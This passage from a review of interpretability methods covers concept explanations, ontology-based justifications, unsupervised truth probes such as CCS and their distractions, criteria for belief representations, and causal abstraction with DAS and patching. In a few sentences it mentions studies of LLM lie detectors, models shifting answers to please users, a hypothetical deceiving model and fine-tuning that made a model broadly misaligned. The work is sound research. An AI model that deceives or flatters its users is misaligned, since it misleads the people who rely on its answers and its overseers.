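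- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both a boat and the sea. The abductive explanations are {harbour} and {boat, sea}. Changing the prediction requires removing at least one concept from each, so the contrastive explanations are {harbour, boat} and {harbour, sea}. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of explanation together.

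Checking that a set is sufficient could require testing every combination of the other concepts, and with 300 concepts there are far too many. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction, so they only need to erase all the other concepts and run the head once. This assumption can fail. If "harbour" alone gives "ship" but restoring "wings" changes the answer to "plane", then {harbour} passes the test without being sufficient. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption, and the paper reports evidence that the assumption is reasonable for its models.

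The researchers tested CLIP, ResNet18 and an older classifier, VGG19, on RIVAL10 and on satellite photographs. A single picture could have thousands of explanations, but in the main experiments ten or fewer usually covered all the pictures they analysed for a given behaviour, such as correctly recognising ships. Some of the most common explanations were strange, such as {fairy} and {coal} for CLIP's correct classifications of satellite pictures as annual crops.

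Such results might come from a fault in the model or in the method. The researchers erase concepts in CLIP's space, so the other models need a map into that space and another back. Erasing one concept can also change the strength of others. One of the three erasure methods first rebuilds the activations from a few concept vectors, and this often changed VGG19's prediction even when nothing was erased. The researchers dropped that method for VGG19, and suggest that VGG19's less plausible explanations may be due to poor maps rather than to the model's own reasoning.

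*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes making networks more robust by finding violations of properties stated in terms of concepts.

### Can a network encode a whole theory?

Con_spec checks one statement at a time. In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) use interpretations to define what it means for a network to encode an entire knowledge base, a set of sentences in some logic. An interpretation makes each basic sentence true or false. If the basic sentences are A and B, there are four interpretations, and the knowledge base "A and B are both true or both false" allows two of them.

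An encoding function assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network, where a state is the list of all its neurons' values. Odense and d'Avila Garcez run the network, feeding each state back in to produce the next, and select the states that it settles into or keeps returning to. They combine the interpretations of these states into one set, S. The network is a neural model of the knowledge base if S is not empty and every interpretation in S makes the knowledge base true. A neural model is a semantic encoding if the sentences that are true in every interpretation in S are exactly those that follow from the knowledge base.

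One of their examples has two neurons, for A and B. At each step, a neuron becomes 1 if

2 − 1 × (its own value) − 1.5 × (the other's value) ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. From (0, 0), both neurons receive 2 and the state becomes (1, 1). From (1, 1), both receive −0.5 and the state returns to (0, 0). The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) also lead to (1, 1). The network therefore ends up alternating between "both false" and "both true", the two interpretations that the knowledge base allows, so it is a semantic encoding. A network that always settled at (1, 1) would only be a neural model. It would make "A is true" hold throughout S, although this doesn't follow from the knowledge base.

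Here S is the union of the sets for the two states, because each state determines the truth of both sentences. In other networks, a state describes only part of the situation. For example, two neurons might encode one of four objects while two others encode its properties. Each state then gives facts about one object, and S is the intersection of the sets, which contains only the interpretations that fit the facts from all the states.

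As with Con_spec, the result depends on the map, in this case whether a network encodes a given knowledge base. If any encoding function is allowed, a network with a single stable state can encode any consistent knowledge base, because we can assign that state all the interpretations the knowledge base allows. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that, with enough freedom in matching up states, every physical system implements every automaton.

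They conclude that the encoding function has to preserve some structure, but that which structure depends on the context. The most common restriction gives each basic sentence its own neuron. This rules out arbitrary assignments, but a finite network then can't represent infinitely many basic sentences, as some first-order theories require. A looser restriction lets a pattern across several neurons identify a sentence while another neuron gives its truth value. Most of the systems the framework covers were designed to encode particular knowledge. For an ordinary trained network, someone would first have to find a suitable encoding function.

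### Justifying outputs with an ontology

One can also attach concepts to a trained network from outside, without changing it. An ontology is a set of concepts with logical rules about how they relate. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) wrote an ontology for drawings of trains. Its rules include that a long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train, and that a type B train is either a passenger train or a long freight train.

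They trained three networks to recognise trains of types A, B and C, each with an accuracy of about 99%. For each concept, they then trained a small "mapping network", a probe that predicts from the activations whether the concept applies. Some of these probes had hidden layers, and they needed only 800 examples for training and 200 for validation.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected concepts to be readable if they were relevant to the network's task, and they used the ontology to define relevance. A concept C₁ is relevant to C₂ if, in some situation, C₂ doesn't follow from the known facts but does once C₁ is added, without creating a contradiction. For example, if we know that a train is a freight train, learning that it is long lets us conclude that it is type B, so "long train" is relevant to type B.

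Concepts relevant to a network's task were generally easier to read from that network. "Has an open-roof car", irrelevant to all three tasks, couldn't be read from any of the networks. But "long train" could be read from the type C network, although it was irrelevant there, because most type C trains in the data were long.

Some concepts needed very few neurons. Predicting "war train" from all 10,480 available activations was 97.2% accurate, while four selected activations gave 99.3%.

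For a new picture, the mapping networks supply facts, and a program that reasons with the ontology looks for a minimal set of facts and rules that implies the network's output. If they report a long train and a freight train, the program can justify "type B" by the two rules above. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested 1,000 pictures per network:

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
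|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A justification counts as "correct" here if it used only concepts that the mapping networks had identified correctly. As de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite point out, the network may not have reached its answer this way. The step from "long" and "freight" to "type B" comes from rules that people wrote, whereas Con_spec checks the link between concepts and prediction against the model's own head. Two networks that compute their answers differently would get the same justification if the same concepts could be read from both.

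### Naming features with an ontology

An ontology can also supply names for features. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu use the "is a" relation in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Every cat is an animal, so any part of a picture labelled "cat" also counts as an example of "animal". This gave them 1,177 concepts to compare with neurons and directions, up from 672, without any new labelling.

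Dalal (2024), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, searches for a logical description of what activates a neuron. The positive examples are pictures that activate the neuron to more than 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples are those that activate it to less than 20%. A program uses a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia to look for an expression that provably applies to all the positive examples and can't be proved to apply to any of the negative ones. In practice, Dalal uses a faster, approximate search.

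The proof shows only that the expression fits the labels of those pictures, so Dalal tested the names on new pictures from Google Images. A name counted as confirmed if the neuron was active on at least 80% of the pictures found by searching for that name. Of the 64 neurons, 20 had confirmed names, compared with 27 when GPT-4 proposed the names. But like the definition of detection in the section on sets of inputs, this standard doesn't account for false alarms. The neurons for "building" and "cross walk" were each active on 89% of the pictures matching their names, but the "building" neuron was also active on 72% of the other pictures, compared with 29% for the "cross walk" neuron.

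## Can a concept be found from the relations it must satisfy, without labels?

The methods so far need someone to specify what a concept applies to, by labelling pictures, writing captions or supplying an ontology. For some concepts nobody can do this. Labels for "true" record what people take to be true, which may differ from what a model takes to be true, and no one has labels for how much a model values an outcome. *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Kaarel Hänni and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for such concepts through the relations they obey. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true.

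### Defining a concept by its role

Finding a concept from the relations it must satisfy resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to a theory's new terms. Suppose a theory says that electrons have charge, that things with charge tickle you, and that electrons cause lightning. If we don't know what "electron" and "charge" mean, we can choose the meanings that make these sentences false in the fewest cases.

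Some convoluted meanings will probably fit as well as the intended ones. Hänni and colleagues therefore allow only features of a trained model as candidates, since training should have produced useful ones. They write each relation as an equation between the concept's values on related inputs, such as C(x) + C(not x) = 1. Squaring the amount by which a candidate feature g misses the equation gives a loss, and they look for the feature with the lowest average:

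loss(g) = average of [g(h(x)) + g(h(not x)) − 1]²

A label also fits this scheme, as the equation C(x) = 1 for one input x. Hänni and colleagues argue that if a few equations are enough to find a concept, the concept must be natural for the model. A probe that needs thousands of labels is much weaker evidence that the concept is natural.

### Finding truth by negation

The framework generalises Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS pairs each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is true, but the texts also differ in whether they end in "Yes" or "No". To remove this second difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and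 do the same for "No".

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe that always returned 0.5 would have zero loss. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85, or "yes".

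Negating a statement flips whether it is false, just as it flips whether it is true, so the probe might equally well be measuring falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations on each test set and kept the one that scored higher, which in effect uses one bit of labelled information.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten datasets. Across the five models not trained on most of these datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The paper also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the one being tested. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS may have found knowledge that the model's answers didn't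 reflect, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may simply have been unfamiliar to the model.

One of their comparisons already suggested that negation contributed little to the accuracy. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the two texts in each pair, PCA reached 70.1% without any consistency term.

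### Extending the method to other concepts

Hänni and colleagues suggest equations for several other concepts but had not yet run the experiments. In each case, something other than the intended concept can satisfy the equation.

| Concept | Relation | What else satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, under modus ponens | t(A) × t(if A then B) × (1 − t(B)) = 0 | Any consistent person's beliefs |
| Probability | P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) | Any coherent person's probabilities |
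| Utility | U(A with chance p, otherwise B) = pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B) | The expected value of any quantity |
| Conserved quantity | Q stays constant over time but differs between systems | Any mixture of conserved quantities |

Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". The three factors in the first row can't all be 1, because then A and "if A then B" would be true and B false. If a candidate gives A and "if A then B" 0.9 each but gives B only 0.2, the product is about 0.65, but it should be 0.

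For probabilities, logical truths must also get 1 and contradictions must get 0. Together, these three conditions guarantee that the numbers come from some probability distribution over ways the world could be, but not that this distribution is the model's own.

Hänni and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for utility. Suppose a coin toss decides between a 600-kilometre trip and staying at home. The expected distance is ½ × 600 + ½ × 0 = 300 kilometres, which satisfies the utility equation whether or not the model's utility depends on distance. The equation therefore can't distinguish the model's utility from any other quantity it can average. Hänni and colleagues suggest using prompts or extra training to make preferences more prominent in the activations, but this relies on something other than the equation.

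The intended test for conserved quantities is a model that predicts how a physical system changes. If energy and momentum are both conserved, so is any weighted sum of them. The search would therefore, at best, find the subspace that the familiar quantities span.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

CCS has the same weakness, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions cats, a probe can return 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, even though the probe in this example answers "yes" only to questions that mention cats.

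A second theorem covers imperfect probes. In the earlier example, replacing each probability with 1 minus its value changes 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer from "yes" to "no". This lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02, because its confidence term is biased towards low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues correct this bias, after which the loss is 0.02 for both pairs of probabilities. One can make the same replacement for any set of questions, so for every probe and every choice of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same corrected loss.

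These theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to standard datasets and trained each kind of probe 50 times. They first gave movie reviews to DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, ending each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The unlabelled methods dropped to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive, which is chance. PCA sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on labels still worked, so the model's activations still contained the information about the review.

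Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. They note that the probe may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, although it seems to have found her belief.

A third experiment makes that simpler explanation less likely. The prompt began with examples in which Alice correctly answered questions about the topic of a text, but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. When that question was about a company, almost half the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. PCA mostly gave the right answer, so this result doesn't extend to every unlabelled method.

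Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's argument that a model would contain so few truth-like features that people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be consistent. Consistency is therefore an unreliable way to separate them from knowledge. In an experiment from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), people's guesses about the gender of blog authors were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

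### Can a better search avoid the distractions?

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where the full method scored between 87% and 100%, the confidence term alone scored between 81% and 100%. The consistency term, which contains the relation the concept must satisfy, scored between 60% and 70% on its own.

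A direction can be consistent for a trivial reason. If activations barely vary along it, the probe returns about 0.5 for every text, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, where truth often happens to be. Schouten and Bloem instead look for a direction θ along which the sum h⁺ + h⁻ is small relative to the activations themselves. This problem has an exact solution, which matches the accuracy of CCS without depending on a random start. The method also shows that CCS is unreliable on some datasets because more than one property flips between the two texts.

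Another response is to remove the distraction before looking for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs and subtracts the averages within each group. If all the "Banana" pairs are in one group, the random word doesn't vary within it, so subtracting the averages removes the word's effect. But if most questions in a group have the same answer, subtracting the averages also removes the signal for truth.

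In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Almost every method sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

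Canavan and colleagues also tried pooling many probes, and combining CCS with labels from the easier task of comparing two numbers' sizes. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably. A brief trial of the cluster method didn't change their conclusions. They did not test richer relations such as modus ponens, so their results are stronger evidence against the existing search methods than against the general idea of finding a concept from the relations it must satisfy.

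Even with richer relations, the search could find a consistent concept other than the intended one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method that searches for logically consistent labels that a model can predict from one another. When the researchers secretly defined a better poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the relations or the model pointed to that definition.

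### When does a truth feature count as a belief?

If consistency isn't enough, one can ask what else a feature would need before we called it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a feature can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
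- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, works for compound statements, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, to determine its output.

Testing for accuracy requires labels again, though only for settled facts. Accuracy alone can't identify a belief either, because "true and easy to check online" applies to almost the same settled facts as "true". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences.

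Use is the hardest requirement to test. If someone shifted a model's activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommended a newspaper for keeping off the rain, that would be evidence of use. But a model whose goal was to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs, and its answers would look quite different. Predicting the effect of changing a belief therefore requires knowing what else guides the output.

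Even a feature that meets all four criteria may not represent the model's own beliefs. A feature for "most Westerners believe this" could be accurate on settled facts, coherent and uniform, and a model trained on Western writing might well use it. Telling the two apart would require questions on which most Westerners are wrong and the model's belief is correct.

### Have more relations and controls narrowed the search?

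Relations have ruled out some candidates for the concept of truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes were almost always right on such statements and almost always wrong on sentences containing "not". By the middle layers, they handled both. Requiring a probe's answer to flip when a statement is negated therefore excludes the early probes, which would have passed a test on plain statements alone.

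Context provides another test, since irrelevant text shouldn't change whether a statement is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that irrelevant text still had a sizeable effect on where statements fell along truth directions. Relevant text also affected their positions, and moving a premise along the direction moved the statements that depended on it.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 models to classify statements as true, false or neither, including conditionals of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they use, such a conditional is neither true nor false when x is false, so it can't be more likely to be true than P is. The measured probabilities rarely met all the constraints exactly, but they were usually close. The median adjustment needed to make them coherent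 was between 0.015 and 0.062 in the three subject areas.

This is weaker evidence for belief than it seems, because the probes learned from labels that followed the same logic. In a more telling test, Dies and colleagues measured how often a belief's probability stayed above a threshold when they conditioned on other statements that the model did not reject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, beliefs that fell below the threshold more often also shifted more when a user challenged them, compared with beliefs of similar probability. The relations between beliefs therefore helped predict behaviour beyond what the individual probabilities could predict.

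The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, worked on others, such as ethics and fiction, but were close to chance at detecting when a model changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on every one, so a general direction exists, but finding it took labels from each domain. Steering along this direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one domain improved them, which is better evidence that the model uses the domain-specific directions.

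One can at least specify whose beliefs a probe should find. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. One can then have the model play someone who disagrees with that belief, and check whether the probe's output matches the default belief or the character's view.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran a similar test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They scored falsehoods that the characters would have believed, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers made it play the roles convincingly but raised these scores by only 0.05. Training that made the same model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical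 atrocities by 0.28.

So a truth direction doesn't have to follow whichever character a model is playing, which answers part of Farquhar and colleagues' worry. But Sturgeon and colleagues used 1,600 labelled statements to find theirs, so their result doesn't show that a search without labels would find the same direction rather than one that follows the character.

Truth is also an unusually favourable case, because logic supplies so many relations that it must satisfy. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to emotion features in language models. The evidence is strongest for the use criterion, since changing the features changes the model's behaviour. But emotions don't entail one another, so it is unclear what coherence would require, and there is no fact that an emotion feature could get right or wrong. A search by relations would therefore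 have few constraints to use for emotions, or for a concept like "has wheels", which obeys no laws as general as those of logic.

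## How can one test whether the network uses the concept as the mapping says?

Changing a feature can change a model's answers without revealing what role the feature plays, as the "and" and "or" networks in the first section showed. To tell such cases apart, we need a hypothesis that predicts the output for every input after every change. Causal abstraction is a way to state and test such hypotheses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it in a general form and argues that a wide range of interpretability methods are special cases of it.

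### An algorithm and a network

Their main example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is four objects, and the question is whether

(a = b) = (c = d)

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, L for the left pair and R for the right:

L = [a = b], R = [c = d], y = [L = R]

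The square brackets mean "true" if the statement inside holds and "false" otherwise.

The network is also a causal model, with a variable for each neuron and rules given by the weights. The one below is a simplified version of a network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built by hand. Let △ be 0 and □ be 1. The first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c)

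With p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute

s = |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q

and the network answers "false" if s is positive and "true" otherwise.

Our hypothesis maps L to the first two neurons and R to the other two. To test it, we take a base input, (△, △, △, □), and a source input, (□, △, △, △). We then run the network on the base, but replace h₁ and h₂ with their values for the source.

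| Run | L | R | Algorithm's output | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | s | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | false | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | false |
| Source | false | true | false | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | false |
| Base with the source's L | false | false | true | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −1.98 | true |

The network passes. Both inputs give "false" on their own, so it could not have passed by copying the source's answer.

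Now suppose someone maps L to h₁ alone. In the source (△, □, △, △), the left pair doesn't match, but h₁ is 0, as it is in the base. Swapping h₁ therefore changes nothing, and the network still outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. The 16 possible inputs here give 256 pairs of base and source. Mapping L to h₁ and h₂ together gives an IIA of 100%, and mapping it to h₁ alone gives 69%. The 69% should be compared with a baseline of 50%, which is the IIA from swapping nothing, because half the sources have the same L as the base. If we test only the pairs whose L differs, the score for h₁ alone falls to 50% and the baseline falls to 0%.

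### Exact and approximate abstraction

The general theory uses two functions. One, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm A is an exact abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(run(N with i)) = run(A with ω(i))

where "run" means computing the values of all the variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

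In the example, τ ignores the neurons in the later layers, groups h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "false". Every mapping of this kind consists of dropping variables, grouping them and merging their values. We only have to choose which neurons belong to L, because running the network on each input then shows which activations go with which value of L. If an input where L is true and another where it is false produced the same activations in those neurons, the hypothesis would fail.

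Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0.5, for example, has no translation because no input produces those values, so an exact abstraction can't be used to predict what the network would do under that intervention.

A single failure among the translatable interventions refutes an exact abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used code to check their hand-built network with three shapes. The check covered 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps for each of L and R, and 531,441 swaps that replaced both variables using two different sources.

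Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually settle for approximate abstraction. They must choose how to measure agreement, which interventions to test and how to combine the results. IIA is the share of outputs that are right. Beckers and colleagues (2019) instead used the largest disagreement. This is safer when rare failures matter, because IIA can be 99% even if the algorithm is always wrong on one kind of input.

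### When variables don't line up with neurons

We could find L in the hand-built network because it had its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail even in a tiny network. Theirs takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

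The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we think h₁ stores x₁. The base input (0, 1) gives activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's x₁ with the source's should make the output "true". But replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

The weights have rotated the two inputs by 20°, so each neuron contains some of both. Rotating the activations back gives new coordinates:

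z₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁, z₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If we swap z₁ and then undo the rotation, the activations are (0.60, 1.28) and the network answers "true", as it should.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation, Q, for networks where nobody knows it in advance. It computes z = Qh for the base and the source, replaces the block of coordinates assigned to a variable, and converts the result back into activations. The algorithm supplies the correct answer after the swap, y\*, and training minimises

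loss(Q) = −average of log P(y\* | base, with the source's block swapped in)

over many pairs of base and source. The network's weights stay fixed, so only Q changes. A rotation is the simplest kind of alignment map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form, an invertible function that gives each variable its own block and puts everything irrelevant to the algorithm in an extra one.

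The learned coordinates aren't unique. Rotating the axes within a block doesn't affect any swap, because a swap replaces the whole block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) characterises which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve an abstraction.

### What DAS found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, using random vectors as the objects. Its accuracy was also perfect on vectors that were not in its training data. They then tested three algorithms that all solve the task but store different intermediate values. The ranges below cover networks and blocks of several sizes.

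| What the algorithm stores | IIA in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 88–100% | 51–67% | 49–53% |
| The left equality only | 85–99% | 54–65% | 50% |
| The identity of the first object | 49–52% | 52–55% | 50–52% |

The first layer fits the obvious algorithm well. By the third layer, DAS does no better than chance, as one would expect if the network had already combined the two equalities. A search over groups of neurons, without rotation, reached only 60% for both equalities in the first layer. The DAS figures may be somewhat too high, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation.

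Since all three algorithms give the right answers, ordinary accuracy could not have distinguished them. But a high IIA does not always establish what a block contains. The second experiment used Google's language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The proposed algorithm stores whether there is a negation and whether the first word (here "taxi") entails the second ("car"). DAS found both variables in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%.

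The researchers then searched inside the entailment block with a second rotation and split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97–98%. So the block stored the words "taxi" and "car" rather than the relation that a taxi is a car. The original test did not detect the difference because swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation between them. In the equality network, a similar search for the first object's identity inside the left-equality block scored 50–51%, so that block seems to store the relation itself.

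The paper also reports running DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The paper treats this as a check that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. The result in the larger networks also shows that, with enough random structure to search, DAS can find directions that control the output of a network that has learned nothing.

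### Current uses and controls

Researchers now use DAS mainly on language models. They originally had to try different block sizes by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the size. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses both versions to study how models choose pronouns. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) searches for syntactic variables in several languages, separately at each layer and each position in a set of sentence templates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. Finding a circle in the activations could not establish this, because it is a claim about the model's algorithm.

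Some recent papers add controls for what a flexible search can achieve on its own. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) measures the effects of swapping a random subspace and of a swap that isn't meant to capture the mechanism, and counts only how far the learned subspace exceeds them. This margin is a better measure than raw IIA, for the same reason that 69% was a poor score in the toy example. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses classifiers built on SAE features to diagnose and improve proposed abstractions, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses simulations to test the metrics themselves.

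### Patching, scrubbing and steering

Activation patching, one of the most common methods in the field, is usually another name for an interchange intervention. Patching a whole component, such as a layer, tests whether the network matches a very simple algorithm, in which the input affects the component and the component affects the output. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections between components. Ablation also fits the theory, but its matching algorithm has a variable for whether the concept has been erased and none for the concept's value, so ablation can show that a network uses the concept but not how it uses it.

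Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making only changes that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. For the base (△, △, △, □), we could replace h₁ and h₂ with their values for (□, □, △, △), because the left pair matches in both. The answer should remain "false". We also give connections outside the hypothesis activations from random inputs. The full procedure works backwards from the output through every connection in the network, and the score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

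Scrubbing never gives a variable a new value, so it doesn't check what would happen if L changed. It also can't reject a hypothesis for being too detailed. If every variable in the hypothesis records the entire input, the only permitted replacement is the input itself, and the network passes the test no matter what it computes.

Steering can be misleading as a test because it can push activations to values that no input produces. Suppose a neuron is 0 for every input, but raising it to 1 would change the network's answer. Steering the neuron to 1 would have an effect, while an interchange intervention, which uses the neuron's value from another input, would only replace 0 with 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues conclude that a successful interchange analysis shows how to control a network, but that successful steering doesn't necessarily show how the network reasons.

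### Can an intervention create the effect it measures?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that interchange interventions can still have this problem when they swap a direction instead of a whole neuron or layer, even though every value they insert comes from a real input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 for both inputs, but would change the answer if it were 1. Swapping either neuron from A into B does nothing, and neither does swapping both. Now we swap only the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), using the rule

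h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The projections are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so the rule adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to B's activations. They change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the network's answer changes. The projection depends on the input only through the first neuron, which has no effect on the answer. The answer changes because the rule also changes the second neuron, which carries no information about the input. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's part of the direction disconnected and the second's dormant, and regard the variable that v appears to encode as an interpretability illusion.

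Makelov et al. (2023) expect such misleading directions to be common in the MLP layers of language models. The hidden neurons of these layers affect the rest of the model only through one matrix, and changes along many directions have no effect through it. In one experiment, a model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov et al. also showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights, which may explain why people can sometimes change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

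In the same paper, DAS also successfully found a direction for the names' positions within the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. Further experiments on the mechanism supported this finding. So Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS, but they want evidence for a direction beyond its effect on the output.

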